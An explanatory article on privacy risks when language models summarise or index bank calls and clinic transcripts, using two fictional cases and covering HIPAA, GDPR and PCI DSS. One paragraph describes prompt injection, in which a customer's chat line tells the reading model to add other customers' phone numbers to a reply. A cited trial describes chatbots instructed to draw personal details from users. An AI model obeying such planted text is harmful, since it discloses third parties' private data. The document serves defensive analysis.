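# Security risks when language models process chat logs, transcripts and free-text records

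## What conversational records contain and how a language model handles them

A conversational record is a chat log, a transcript of a call or clinic visit, a message thread, or a free-text note based on a conversation. Banks and hospitals have kept such records for decades, both as evidence in complaints and to help whoever deals with the customer or patient next, but staff seldom read more than a small sample. Large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce text in response to input, have made it worthwhile to process the rest. They can summarise a call, draft a doctor's note from a visit or sort a year of complaints. Many organisations rent a model from a provider, a company that runs it for them and receives the text they send.

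A customer database stores phone numbers in their own column, so an administrator can restrict that column to people who need it. Conversations aren't sorted into columns by type of information, so a column-level access rule can't single out a phone number mentioned in one.

### Two fictional conversations

Take a bank customer who disputes a card payment, and a patient whose hands shake. Both texts below have the form in which speech recognition software often delivers a conversation, without speaker labels and with mistakes. First the bank call:

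> Card services, can I take your name. It's Helen oak a four. How can I help, Helen. There's a payment on my card, the one ending 4471, two hundred and forty dollars on the ninth to Lakeside Gaming, and I didn't make it. Could anyone else have used the card. My husband maybe, Daniel, he's been gambling again since he lost his job. I've moved out, I'm at my sister Ruth's on Alder Street, so please don't post anything to the house and don't tell him where I am. What's the best number for you. 937 555 143.

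Then the clinic visit:

> Morning Mr Reyes, what brings you in. I've been dizzy for two weeks and my hands shake. Any medication. Just the hydralazine, 25 at night, for my nerves. Does anyone in the family have anything similar. My brother Luis, he got tested in spring and he has Huntington's, he hasn't told his kids yet. Have you had the test. No, and I don't want work hearing about it, I drive the school bus in Millbrook.

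Helen's surname is Okafor, and her number ends in 0143. Mr Reyes said hydroxyzine, which treats anxiety. Hydralazine treats high blood pressure.

A bank's database has columns for Helen's name, phone number and card, but none for the other details in her call. Those details include the gambling and job loss of Daniel, who took no part in the call. The most dangerous detail is Alder Street, where Ruth lives and Helen is hiding from her husband, because the address column still lists the old house. The bank stores the whole call as one block of text in a single column, so the administrator can grant access to all of it or none of it. An analyst who needs only the disputed amount can therefore also see where Helen is hiding.

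Nearly every sentence in the clinic visit is health information, and some of it is about other people. Because Huntington's disease is inherited, Luis's result is also information about Mr Reyes, whose own risk it raises, and about Luis's children, who do not know. The job and the town could together identify someone, since Millbrook may have only a handful of school bus drivers.

Labelling sensitive words is not enough, because how sensitive a word is depends on its context. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data*, start from a Chinese standard that sorts health data into five levels and puts sexually transmitted infections at the top. Under their rules, a confirmed case of syphilis in a particular person stays at level five, while a suspected or ruled-out case drops to level two. Their test sentences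 also vary whose result is reported, from "I have tested positive" to "My mother has tested positive". Matching against a word list would miss both distinctions. Level two may be too low for a ruled-out infection, since the sentence still reveals that somebody thought a test was worthwhile.

### What people disclose, and about whom

The largest counts come from chats with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, because users can export and donate their own histories. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and used a language model to label them. The model flagged 34.5% as containing personal information. Among the flagged messages, 25.1% concerned jobs and education, 18.7% lifestyle and habits, and 11.6% mood or personality. Personal identifiers accounted for 2.0%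 and account credentials for 1.9%, so software that looks for names and numbers would find only a small part of what people disclose. The flagged messages were spread almost evenly through each user's history, with an average of 52.2% in the first half, so neither half can be safely skipped.

Health comes up often even in conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found personal health data in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations donated by the same group of users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports personal data in 51% of health conversations and in more than half of those about job searches and drafting emails. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), real mental health conversations contained an average of 9.11 personal attributes each. Longer conversations tended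 to contain more, though the correlation was weak (0.246).

Many of these details are about someone other than the user. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, read 200 ChatGPT conversations by hand. One user who wanted advice on a housing complaint pasted in a whole email exchange, including the names, addresses and phone numbers of both the user and the staff member who handled the complaint. Another asked for help with code that contained two phone numbers the task did not need. Daniel and Ruth are in the same position as that staff member, since they did not agree to anything and do not know that the record exists.

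### Why conversation draws out more than a form

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran a randomised trial in which 502 people each talked to one of twelve chatbots, built by combining three models with four sets of instructions. One set produced an ordinary chatbot. The other three told the chatbot to ask for personal details, either directly, after first giving some useful help, or with sympathy and stories about other people. More than 90% of the participants who talked to a chatbot that asked for personal details disclosed some, while those who talked to an ordinary one disclosed almost none.

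The researchers later gave a separate group of 50 people an optional form, and 24% filled in any of it. This comparison is weaker than the trial because people were not randomly assigned to the form or a chatbot. Still, the answers differed greatly in depth. On the form's open question, people gave answers such as a liking for country music, while a participant who asked a sympathetic chatbot for honeymoon advice went on to describe a mother's opposition to the marriage. Sympathetic chatbots gathered fewer details than blunt questions did, but participants saw less risk in them and reported giving them fewer false answers.

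Although a third of real messages contain personal information, ordinary chatbots drew almost none in a trial, probably because the participants had no problem of their own to solve. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students disclosed what they thought the chatbot needed for a good answer, and some left their details in because they expected removing them to make the answer slightly less accurate. Zhang and colleagues saw disclosure build up over a conversation, as a user who had given ChatGPT the role of therapist answered each piece of advice with more specifics. Disclosure also varies with the chatbot's role. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found personal information in more than 35% of turns when people treat the chatbot as a companion, compared with 18–20% when they use it as an adviser or assistant. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that a chatbot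 that remembered earlier sessions drew more opinions and personal experiences than one in the control group.

People who share personal information with chatbots are at least partly aware that it is sensitive. Over 80% of respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above emails and below phone calls. Customers bring real problems to a bank's or clinic's assistant, and the assistant asks them questions, so its logs are likely to contain more personal information than the ChatGPT counts suggest, although none of these studies measured such logs.

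### What transcription garbles

Speech recognition introduces transcription errors, which typed chats do not have. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the errors in telecom and retail calls were mainly in names, phone numbers, order numbers and email addresses. Names were sometimes wrong even after the caller had spelled them out. *Auto Review* (2025) gives examples from phone calls about insurance benefits, where "Sabrina A" became "Rina A" and long reference numbers lost or gained a digit.

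Overall accuracy figures don't show how often systems get names wrong. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared dictation systems and found that every one transcribed names less accurately than other words. The largest gap was 9.7 percentage points, but names made up only 183 of 10,776 words, so even that gap added only about 0.2 points to the total error rate. The evidence for these gaps is limited, since only the largest remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and no system had a clear gap on quiet recordings. Noise seems to cause much of the problem, and call centres are noisy. Ordinary spontaneous speech also leads to errors. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found that about 10% of the transcript was wrong for young British men.

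In a medical transcript, one word can matter more than all the others. Behling (2026), in *MedWER*, points out that a transcript can be 95% correct and still name the wrong drug, as happened in Mr Reyes's case. *WER is Unaware* (2025) counts dropping the "no" before "chest pain", or changing 10mg to 100mg, among the most severe errors.

Mistakes in a transcript can hide a detail from software without hiding it from people. *DialogPII* (2026), a collection of artificial dialogues for testing detection tools, warns that transcription errors and mixed-up speakers may make sensitive information harder to find. A filter that looks for ten-digit phone numbers misses the nine digits in Helen's call. A person who notices that the last group is one digit short has 37 possible numbers to try.

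### The path of a transcript through a deployment

Barberá (2025), in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, a report for the EU's data protection board that does not state the board's official position, divides a rented model service into the user's input, the provider's interface, the processing with its logs, and the output. A recorded call has a longer journey. This is how Helen's might go:

| Step | What now exists | Who can read it |
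|---|---|---|
| Recording | An audio file | Supervisors, quality reviewers, the company that runs the phone system |
| Transcription | A text file, often with a second copy of the audio | The speech recognition supplier, if the bank uses an outside one |
| Storage | The transcript in the case system and its backups | Case workers, analysts, database administrators |
| Prompt | The transcript inside a longer text | Developers who can open the application's debugging records |
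| Model | The same text on the provider's servers | Provider staff with access, and possibly the provider's cloud supplier |
| Answer | A summary or a reply | Whoever asked, and everyone who later opens the case |
| Logs | Prompts and answers, at the bank and often at the provider | The bank's engineers, the provider's reviewers |
| Search index | Passages of the call in searchable form | Anyone whose question matches, unless the index checks permissions |
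| Training | Examples in a dataset, and traces in a model | The data team, and possibly anyone who can question the model |

The middle of this table covers what happens when a case worker asks for a summary of the dispute. The application combines an instruction, the transcript and perhaps some earlier notes. The model's context is all the text it has available when it answers. The context has no columns either, and any sentence in it can turn up in the answer. Suppose the summary mentions that the customer now lives on Alder Street, and the case belongs to a joint account. Daniel may then be able to read the address in his banking app without anyone having broken into anything.

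Providers can keep logs of prompts and answers after the model has responded. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's paid service for using OpenAI's models, Microsoft may capture a sample of prompts and answers when automatic checks flag possible misuse, and an employee may read it. According to a forum answer on Microsoft Q&A (2026), the service retains text for up to 30 days by default and does not train models on it. OpenAI describes an arrangement for certain approved customers that keeps their text in encrypted logs, which no person reviews unless the law requires it. Users seem to worry less about retention than about collection. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, found that 43.7% of Reddit posts on security and privacy dealt with what the platforms collect and 9.5% with what they retain.

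The bank needs a search index because it has far more transcripts than fit into one context. Software splits each transcript into passages and computes an embedding for each, which is a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Passages about similar things get similar numbers. In retrieval, the system finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of a question and places them in the model's context. Barberá works through an example in which a kitchen equipment company connects a chatbot to its customer records in this way. At the bank, an employee who asks about complaints over gambling sites could receive passages from Helen's call without having heard of her.

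Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on an organisation's own examples, for instance to make it write in the bank's tone. The model can later reproduce passages from those examples, which is called memorisation. Some chatbots also keep notes about a user from one session to the next. Zaman and Hoque compared ChatGPT's saved notes with the messages just before them and found no explicit user request for over 95% of the notes. They identified requests by matching phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, so they may have missed requests worded differently.

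An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as a search of the account system, an email program or a refund button. For an agent, the list of readers in the table's last column is open-ended, because it includes everyone the tools can reach.

### Old, changed and new risks

*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2023) classifies 321 incidents by what AI contributed to each. In this taxonomy, AI creates a risk when its abilities or needs make the risk possible. It exacerbates a risk that has another root cause when it increases the risk's scale, scope, frequency or intensity. Otherwise, it leaves the risk unchanged. The incidents date from 2012 to 2023 and many involve face recognition, so the definitions apply to conversational records better than the proportion of incidents in each category would.

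A bank employee who knows Daniel could open the transcript and tell him where his wife is staying. This risk doesn't depend on a language model, and it already existed when employees kept handwritten notes.

A changed risk is an existing one that language models make larger or cheaper to exploit. Suppose a thief has a million stolen transcripts and wants to find every customer who is hiding from a partner. A person who spends five minutes on each transcript would need about forty working years. A language model can sort them at a price the thief might well pay.

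Prompt injection is a new risk that arises only when a model reads the records. For example, a customer could write a sentence in a support chat that tells the reader to add other customers' phone numbers to the reply. A clerk would ignore the sentence, but a model may treat it as an instruction.

The line between old and changed risks is less clear than the definitions suggest. Lee and colleagues count data breaches from poor security among the risks that AI exacerbates, because AI systems need so much data. Likewise, in the case of Helen's call, theft from a log or a search index is an old risk, but without the model the bank would have had little reason to store her sister's address in either.

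## Rules and safeguards for patient conversations in healthcare

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, protects the record of a conversation only when certain organizations hold it. These are "covered entities" (health plans, claims clearinghouses and care providers that handle business such as billing electronically) and the companies that handle patient information for them. Information they hold about someone's health, care or payment for care is protected health information (PHI) if it identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services, applies this definition to speech as well as to paper and electronic records. What Mr Reyes says during his visit is therefore PHI, and so are the recording, the transcript and the note that a model drafts from them. If he describes his symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot at home, HIPAA doesn't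 cover the chat, because the chatbot company isn't working for his clinic.

HIPAA's Privacy Rule limits what organisations may do with protected health information (PHI), and its Security Rule governs how they protect electronic copies. A clinic doesn't need a patient's consent under HIPAA to use PHI for treatment, payment or operations, so it may have software write clinical notes without asking patients to sign a consent form. Some US states separately require everyone in a conversation to agree to a recording.

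### Contracts with scribe companies

An AI scribe records a visit and drafts the doctor's note. The company that sells it to a clinic is a business associate, HIPAA's term for an outside company that handles PHI for a covered entity. If the scribe company rents its language model from another company, that company is a business associate too, even if the clinic has never dealt with it.

HIPAA requires a written contract at each link in this chain. The contract must set out the permitted uses of the PHI and require the company to follow the Security Rule's safeguards and report any use outside those terms. The company must also hold subcontractors to the same restrictions and, where feasible, return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends. Clinics have long signed such contracts with typing services, and the same duties suit a company that processes PHI with a model.

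The use of transcripts to train models needs more attention. HIPAA lets a contract permit a scribe company to use PHI for its own "management and administration", which the company might take to include improving its product. The contract may also let the company de-identify transcripts. A business associate needs that permission, according to HHS, but the Privacy Rule does not restrict what it does with a transcript once it is properly de-identified. A clinic that overlooks this clause may have agreed to let the company train a commercial model on the clinic's de-identified transcripts.

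HHS published changes to the Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026. Hellman (2026), in *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, explains that contracts that already complied can stand until their next renewal or change, or until January 18, 2028 at the latest, provided nobody renews or changes them between January 19 and July 19, 2027. From July 19, 2027, clinics will have 15 calendar days instead of 30 to answer a patient's request for a copy of the record, with one possible extension. This gives clinics another reason to decide what happens to recordings after the doctor has approved the note, because they will also have to find and hand over any recordings they keep as part of the medical record.

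### How much of the chart a model may receive

The Privacy Rule's minimum necessary standard requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what is needed for a purpose. The standard binds both covered entities and business associates, according to the regulation's text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* explains that each organisation must write down which staff need access, to which kinds of PHI and under what conditions. A hospital may give everyone involved in treatment access to entire medical records, as needed, but its policy must say so explicitly and justify it.

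The standard doesn't apply when a health care provider requests or receives PHI for treatment, so a neurologist who takes over Mr Reyes's care can have his whole chart. A company that runs a language model isn't a health care provider, so on a plain reading the clinic must still limit what it sends to the company, even if a doctor will use the model's answer to treat Mr Reyes.

Billing is an example of how the standard applies. Software that picks billing codes for the visit needs the symptoms, the examination and perhaps the medication, but not Luis's test result or the school bus. Luis's illness also counts as genetic information about Mr Reyes under HIPAA, and most health plans may not use it to decide on coverage or price. If the clinic attaches the full transcript to an insurance claim, the insurer learns a fact that it may not use for underwriting and that Mr Reyes had good reason to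 keep private.

The standard is harder to apply when nobody knows in advance which notes matter. A clerk who wants last month's blood results can request exactly those, but a doctor who asks a model whether Mr Reyes has ever had similar symptoms can't list the relevant notes, because finding them is the model's task. The simplest design puts the whole chart in the model's context every time. However, the regulation, as reproduced by Bricker Graydon, forbids using an entire medical record unless someone has specifically justified it as reasonably necessary. A hospital could probably justify using the whole chart to summarize a patient's history, but would struggle to justify it for a tool that writes appointment reminders.

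Giving a language model more of a patient's notes than it needs raises privacy concerns even if no person reads the extra notes. HIPAA's definition of "use" includes analysis inside an organisation, and sending the notes to an outside provider is a disclosure. The extra notes can also end up in the model's answer or in a log. The hospital can send fewer of them by searching the chart on its own systems first and giving the model only the passages the search finds.

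### What an audit log misses

The Security Rule requires organisations to restrict electronic PHI to people and software programs they have granted access rights. Organisations must also give each user a unique identity, and record and examine activity in systems that contain PHI. Because the access requirement covers software programs, a clinic has to decide what its AI assistant may open, just as it does for a nurse.

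Suppose a receptionist asks the assistant which of tomorrow's patients may need extra time. The assistant searches forty notes and names Mr Reyes, explaining that his brother has Huntington's disease and that Mr Reyes hasn't been tested for it. When a person opens a file directly, the audit log is a fair guide to what that person could have learned. But if the assistant opens files through its own account, the log shows only that the assistant read forty notes at 9:14. Thirty-nine of them contributed nothing to the answer, and the log doesn't record that the receptionist learned about the brother's diagnosis.

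The clinic can close this gap by recording who asked, what they asked, which notes the assistant used and what it answered. It should also make the assistant search with the receptionist's access rights instead of its own. But the fuller log also contains PHI. *SoK* (Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of privacy in medical language models, warns that identifiers can resurface in logs, temporary exports and monitoring dashboards even when the underlying dataset meets the legal standard. It also describes engineers keeping identifiers in their working files because it makes debugging easier. The review doesn't measure how often this happens, but the risk is a good reason to protect the assistant's logs as strictly as the patient's chart.

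Encryption extends easily to recordings, transcripts and search indexes. It protects Mr Reyes if someone steals a disk, but not if an authorised user asks the model something they shouldn't, because the model must work on readable text. Under the current Security Rule, encryption is "addressable", which means an organisation can decline to use it after documenting why encryption isn't reasonable and adopting an equivalent measure where one is reasonable.

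HHS proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025, which would make encryption and multi-factor authentication mandatory with few exceptions. It hasn't taken effect, and the government's regulatory agenda now lists it as a "long-term action", with final action projected for July 2027 instead of May 2026, according to the law firm McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, concluded in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) that HHS still intends to finalise at least some of the proposal.

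The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, the largest health data breach in US history, has strengthened the case for new rules, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026). Makers of medical record software object to how the proposed rule is drafted. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) complains that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. A clinic that buys a scribe today must meet the old rule, but it would be wise to encrypt everything anyway.

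### Two legal routes to de-identified status

A clinic doesn't have to remove names before a business associate processes a transcript. De-identification matters when the clinic or the business associate wants to use the text for something else, such as research or a commercial product, because de-identified text is no longer protected health information (PHI).

Safe Harbor, the more commonly used route, has two conditions. The organisation must first remove 18 types of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. The list includes names, phone numbers, email addresses, record and account numbers, places smaller than a state, and all parts of dates except the year. The first three digits of a ZIP code can stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. The list applies to free text as much as to database columns. For Mr Reyes's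 visit, it works out like this:

| Words in the transcript | Treatment under Safe Harbor |
|---|---|
| "Mr Reyes" | Remove the name |
| "My brother Luis" | Remove "Luis", because relatives' names count |
| "in Millbrook" | Remove the town |
| "tested in spring" | Safest to remove "in spring", since only the year of a date can stay |
| "dizzy for two weeks" | Can stay, as a duration rather than a date |
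| "hydralazine, 25 at night" | Can stay, although it's the wrong drug |
| "he has Huntington's, he hasn't told his kids yet" | Can stay |
| "I drive the school bus" | Can stay, unless the job is unique enough to identify him |

The text now describes a school bus driver with shaking hands whose brother has Huntington's disease and hasn't told his children. A colleague at the depot would probably recognise the driver.

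The second condition of Safe Harbor may apply here, because it requires that the organisation have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information, alone or with other information, to identify the patient. The clinic can plausibly meet this condition if it sends the text to a university in another state, but if the recipient is a firm that manages the local school district's staff, the clinic can hardly say it didn't know the patient could be identified. The recording is harder to release than the transcript because the 18 types of identifier include voice prints, and someone could make one from Mr Reyes's speech even after an editor has cut out every name.

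Expert Determination is the other route. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must determine that the risk of an expected recipient identifying the patient is very small, even with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. This suits conversations better than a fixed list does, because the expert can consider the job and the illness together and change "I drive the school bus" to "I drive for work". It also costs more, and the expert has to judge how well a recipient using a language model could search for clues, a judgement that re-identification studies have made harder.

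HHS acknowledges that both methods leave a very small risk of identification. The organisation may replace the name with a code so that it can link the record back to Mr Reyes later. It must not derive the code from information about him, such as his initials or birth date, or disclose how to reverse it.

### Therapy notes and addiction treatment

HIPAA gives stronger protection to psychotherapy notes. These are a mental health professional's notes on what was said in a counselling session, kept separate from the rest of the medical record. With limited exceptions, anyone other than the therapist who wrote them needs the patient's written authorisation to use them, even for treatment. The protection doesn't cover medication, session times, test results or summaries of the diagnosis and treatment plan.

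An AI scribe can easily undo the separation between psychotherapy notes and the general chart. If it files a detailed account of a therapy session in the general chart, that account isn't a psychotherapy note, however intimate the content. A therapist who wants the stronger protection has to store the account elsewhere and keep the clinic's search tool from accessing it. Mr Reyes's visit wouldn't qualify anyway, because he saw a doctor about dizziness, and taking a drug for anxiety doesn't make the visit counselling.

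Federal rules in 42 CFR Part 2 separately protect records from federally assisted addiction treatment programmes. HHS amended them in 2024 to bring them closer to HIPAA, and organisations had to comply by February 16, 2026, as HIPAA Journal reports. A patient can now give a single consent for all future treatment, payment and operations, but the rules still restrict using the records against the patient in legal proceedings. Which rules apply depends on where the information comes from. Ordinary HIPAA rules apply if Mr Reyes tells his doctor that he drinks too much, but Part 2 may apply as well if an addiction programme sends the clinic its notes on his drinking.

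A records department can put a restriction label on a file from the programme. If a model combines text from that file with text from the general chart, the summary has no label unless the software adds one. The clinic can preserve the restriction by labelling every passage from the file in its search index, and any answer that uses one. Otherwise it should leave those records out of the index.

### Official guidance on AI scribes, and the GDPR

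In the United States, HIPAA's general duties apply to AI scribes. In the preamble to its January 2025 Security Rule proposal, HHS stated that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a covered entity or business associate maintains. HHS also expected organisations to include AI tools in their security risk assessments. The current rule already requires a thorough risk assessment, so a clinic can include these tools now.

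NHS England published guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. Under this guidance, the organisation that deploys a scribe is responsible for assessing its effect on patients' privacy and for managing clinical safety, and clinicians should check the draft before using it. A product that summarises a visit as well as transcribing it is likely to count as a medical device. In Mr Reyes's case, a doctor who read the draft might have caught hydralazine in place of hydroxyzine, an error that no privacy safeguard would have caught.

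In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers health data regardless of who holds it, with few exceptions, and sets stricter conditions for it than for most other personal data. The UK has its own version. A hospital needs a legal basis for processing the data, must collect no more than it needs, and must have a contract with any company that processes the data for it. In practice, these requirements resemble HIPAA's rules on permitted purposes, minimum necessary use and business associates.

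HIPAA and the GDPR differ more in how they treat text without names. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) explains that data with codes in place of identifiers generally remain personal data under the GDPR, and only truly anonymous data fall outside it. The edited transcript in the table could pass Safe Harbor and still be personal data in Europe, because someone could reasonably work out who drives the bus. The GDPR would also give Luis rights over his own diagnosis, whereas HIPAA gives the rights over Mr Reyes's chart to Mr Reyes.

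### Whether existing law covers a model trained on records

Some see no need for a separate law. Hallaj and colleagues describe HIPAA as flexible guidance that can adapt as technology changes, but they add that this flexibility leads institutions to differ on what counts as PHI. They write about research data, but their argument also applies to language models. If a model shows Mr Reyes's family history to another patient, the clinic has disclosed PHI without permission, just as if it had sent a letter to the wrong person. The duty to assess risks also applies to any system that holds the information.

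HIPAA and the GDPR mainly govern the direct handling of data, such as who collects it, opens it or passes it on. In *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) argue that this misses how a model can leak, since a trained model can reveal a record that nobody has opened. In one of their scenarios, a hospital uses a note-writing tool that a vendor fine-tuned on old discharge summaries with the identifiers still in them. A doctor starts a line about a cardiology follow-up and accepts the suggested ending, which contains a different patient's name and a phone number. Every user had permission to use the system, and the access log would look normal.

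That case is at least clearly a disclosure of PHI, but others are harder to classify. A model might reproduce, without a name, a rare sequence of tests and drugs that only one patient ever had. Or someone might be able to tell from a model's behaviour that a particular person's records were in its training data. If the developer trained it only on people with Huntington's disease, knowing that Luis's records were included would reveal his diagnosis. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act adds duties to manage risk but sets no limit on how much a model may memorise. Their scenarios are illustrations rather than real incidents. They acknowledge that nobody has measured well how common or severe such leaks are, and that an ordinary data breach is often an easier way to get the same information.

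The critics' case is strongest on the legal status of the model itself. Suppose a company trains a model on transcripts that passed Safe Harbor, then tests it and finds that it reproduces Mr Reyes's visit closely enough to identify him. Tonekaboni and colleagues think such evidence could call into question whether the "no actual knowledge" condition is met, although how that condition applies to models remains uncertain. Because a company can avoid this knowledge by not testing, the rule may discourage a check that would protect patients. Expert Determination avoids some of this problem if the expert's documented analysis includes attempts to extract records from the model.

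The EU's data protection board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting that data from it, or obtaining the data through questions even by accident, is insignificant. The board gave no numerical threshold. If a model fails this test, patients' rights over their data may extend to the model, including the right to erasure. That right is difficult to honour because a developer can't simply delete one visit from a trained model.

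Existing law therefore holds a hospital responsible for a leak through a model but doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Tonekaboni and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on what a person must already know to trigger the leak and how easily the leaked information could identify the patient. A model that produces Mr Reyes's history when anyone asks for a sample note about a dizzy bus driver needs tighter access controls and more testing than one that does so only for a doctor who already has his chart open.

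## Rules and safeguards for customer conversations in banking

No single US law covers a bank's conversations the way HIPAA covers a clinic's. Helen's call falls under a card industry standard, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (the main federal law on financial privacy) and the rules on disputed card payments. If she had also asked the bank's brokerage arm to sell shares, securities rules would apply to that request. Some of these rules push a firm to delete records that others require it to keep.

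Banks commonly record service calls to investigate fraud, check how staff treat customers and keep evidence for complaints. Many financial firms now use language models. Summarising text and extracting information from it is the most common use of generative AI among US brokerage firms, according to *GenAI*, a review by FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Duane Morris, cites a June 2026 KPMG survey in which 51% of banks were piloting AI agents.

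### Card details in recordings

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. PCI SSC, a council set up by the large card companies, writes the standard. It is not a law, but banks and shops accept it in their contracts with the card networks. The current version, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024 and added no requirements to the previous version, according to PCI SSC's *Just Published*. A revision may follow, since PCI SSC invited comments on version 4.0.1 until July 20 in its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026).

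Under the standard, a bank may keep the long card number if needed, but must make it unreadable wherever it stores it, for example by encrypting it or keeping only the last four digits. It may not keep the short security code, even encrypted, once the card's issuer has authorised the payment, though issuers have a narrow exception for their own issuing work. The code helps show that the payer has the card in hand, so a thief who finds both numbers in a transcript may be able to shop online as the cardholder.

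The ban extends to audio files, according to PCI SSC's *Are audio/voice recordings permitted to contain sensitive authentication data?* A bank must make every effort to keep the code out of the recording, and must delete it immediately after authorisation if it is recorded anyway. If a bank has a legitimate reason why it cannot delete the code, it needs compensating controls, including a yearly risk assessment and barriers that stop people from reaching the code or querying the recordings.

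Those barriers matter to anyone who wants to process old calls with a language model. A bank may have years of recordings that comply only because nobody can search them. Once the bank transcribes and indexes them, an employee can find the security codes by typing a question, and the bank can no longer justify keeping the recordings as they are.

Banks use two techniques to keep the card security code out of call recordings. In one, the employee or the payment software pauses the recording while the customer reads out the card details. This is cheap, but the employee still hears the details, and people forget to press pause. The pause also leaves a gap in the recording, which is a problem if a law requires the bank to record the whole call.

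In the other technique, the customer types the digits on the phone's keypad. Each key makes its own pair of tones, which software could turn back into digits, so the system replaces them with neutral tones before they reach the employee or the recorder. Paytia (2026), a company in this business, describes an insurance broker that takes about 1,200 renewal payments a week this way. The broker's employee sees only the last four digits and whether the payment went through, and the recording continues without a gap. In a typed chat, a link to a separate payment page keeps the digits out of the employee's view and the chat log.

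Neither technique stops a customer who reads out the card number before anyone asks for it. A filter can search the transcript for the number, but a transcription error can hide it, as with Helen's phone number. Card numbers contain a check digit, which helps filters tell them from other long numbers, but one misheard digit always makes the check fail. A filter that removes only numbers with a valid check digit would then leave the misheard number in the transcript, even though the real 16-digit number is one of only 16 that differ from it by one digit and pass the check. The security code is harder to detect because it has no check digit and looks like a house number or an amount.

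### Every copy of one card number

Suppose Helen ends her call by paying an overdue $60 fee with a card from another bank, and the call recording captures the card number and security code as she reads them out. Her bank then transcribes the call, uses a provider's model to summarize it, and indexes the transcript.

| Copy | What PCI DSS requires | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Make the number unreadable and delete the code once the issuer authorises the payment | Gramm-Leach-Bliley safeguards |
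| Transcript | The same | Gramm-Leach-Bliley safeguards |
| Summary | The same, if the model repeats the digits | Gramm-Leach-Bliley safeguards, and a two-year rule if the summary is the bank's evidence of how it handled the dispute |
| Search index | The same for the stored passages, with no specific rule for embeddings | Gramm-Leach-Bliley safeguards |
| Provider's log | The same, and the bank must check the provider's compliance | Rules on outside suppliers |

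Since March 2025, PCI DSS has not accepted disk encryption alone as protection for card numbers stored on a server, because a running system decrypts the disk for anyone who can log in. The bank has to encrypt the transcript file itself or shorten the card number in it. Shortening is more practical for a search index, which works on readable passages.

The embedding is the least certain entry in the table. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct much of a passage from its embedding, so the bank should remove the card details before computing the embedding.

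The bank itself can't remove card data from the provider's log. PCI DSS requires a written agreement in which the provider accepts responsibility for the card data it handles, and the bank must check the provider's compliance at least once a year. A bank that never meant to send card data to a model may have no such agreement with the model's provider. The summary, the index and the log all derive from the transcript, so the bank should remove the card digits from the transcript before any other software reads it.

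In her original call, Helen gave only the last four digits of her card, which PCI DSS allows the bank to store and display. Her sister's street isn't card data. The transcript could therefore pass a card security assessment and still lead Daniel to her.

PCI SSC's *AI Principles* requires only that AI systems comply with whatever PCI standards already apply. It recommends keeping unprotected card data out of AI datasets and instead using shortened card numbers or payment tokens, which stand in for the real number. It also recommends logging prompts, where possible, in enough detail to audit them. A complete log copies any card number in the prompt, so a bank can follow both recommendations only if it removes the number before logging the prompt.

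The council added a longer document in October 2026. It recommends explicit human approval whenever an agent acts on readable card data (Pogorelec, *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions*, 2026). It also advises against combining access to sensitive data, outside communication and unrestricted input from untrusted sources in one system. An agent that reads customers' chats, opens their card records and sends emails would have all three, and the council suggests dividing such work among agents with different permissions. The document is only advisory, and the standard prevails where the two differ (IT Business Net, *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments*, 2026).

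### Gramm-Leach-Bliley and the rest of the conversation

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 covers the details that PCI DSS leaves out. The safeguards guidelines that federal regulators wrote for banks define customer information as any record, in any form, that contains nonpublic personal information about a customer. Helen's recording, transcript and summary all qualify, so the bank must protect everything in them, including the parts about Daniel's gambling and Ruth's street. But Helen's mention of Daniel and Ruth does not by itself give them rights over those parts under the act.

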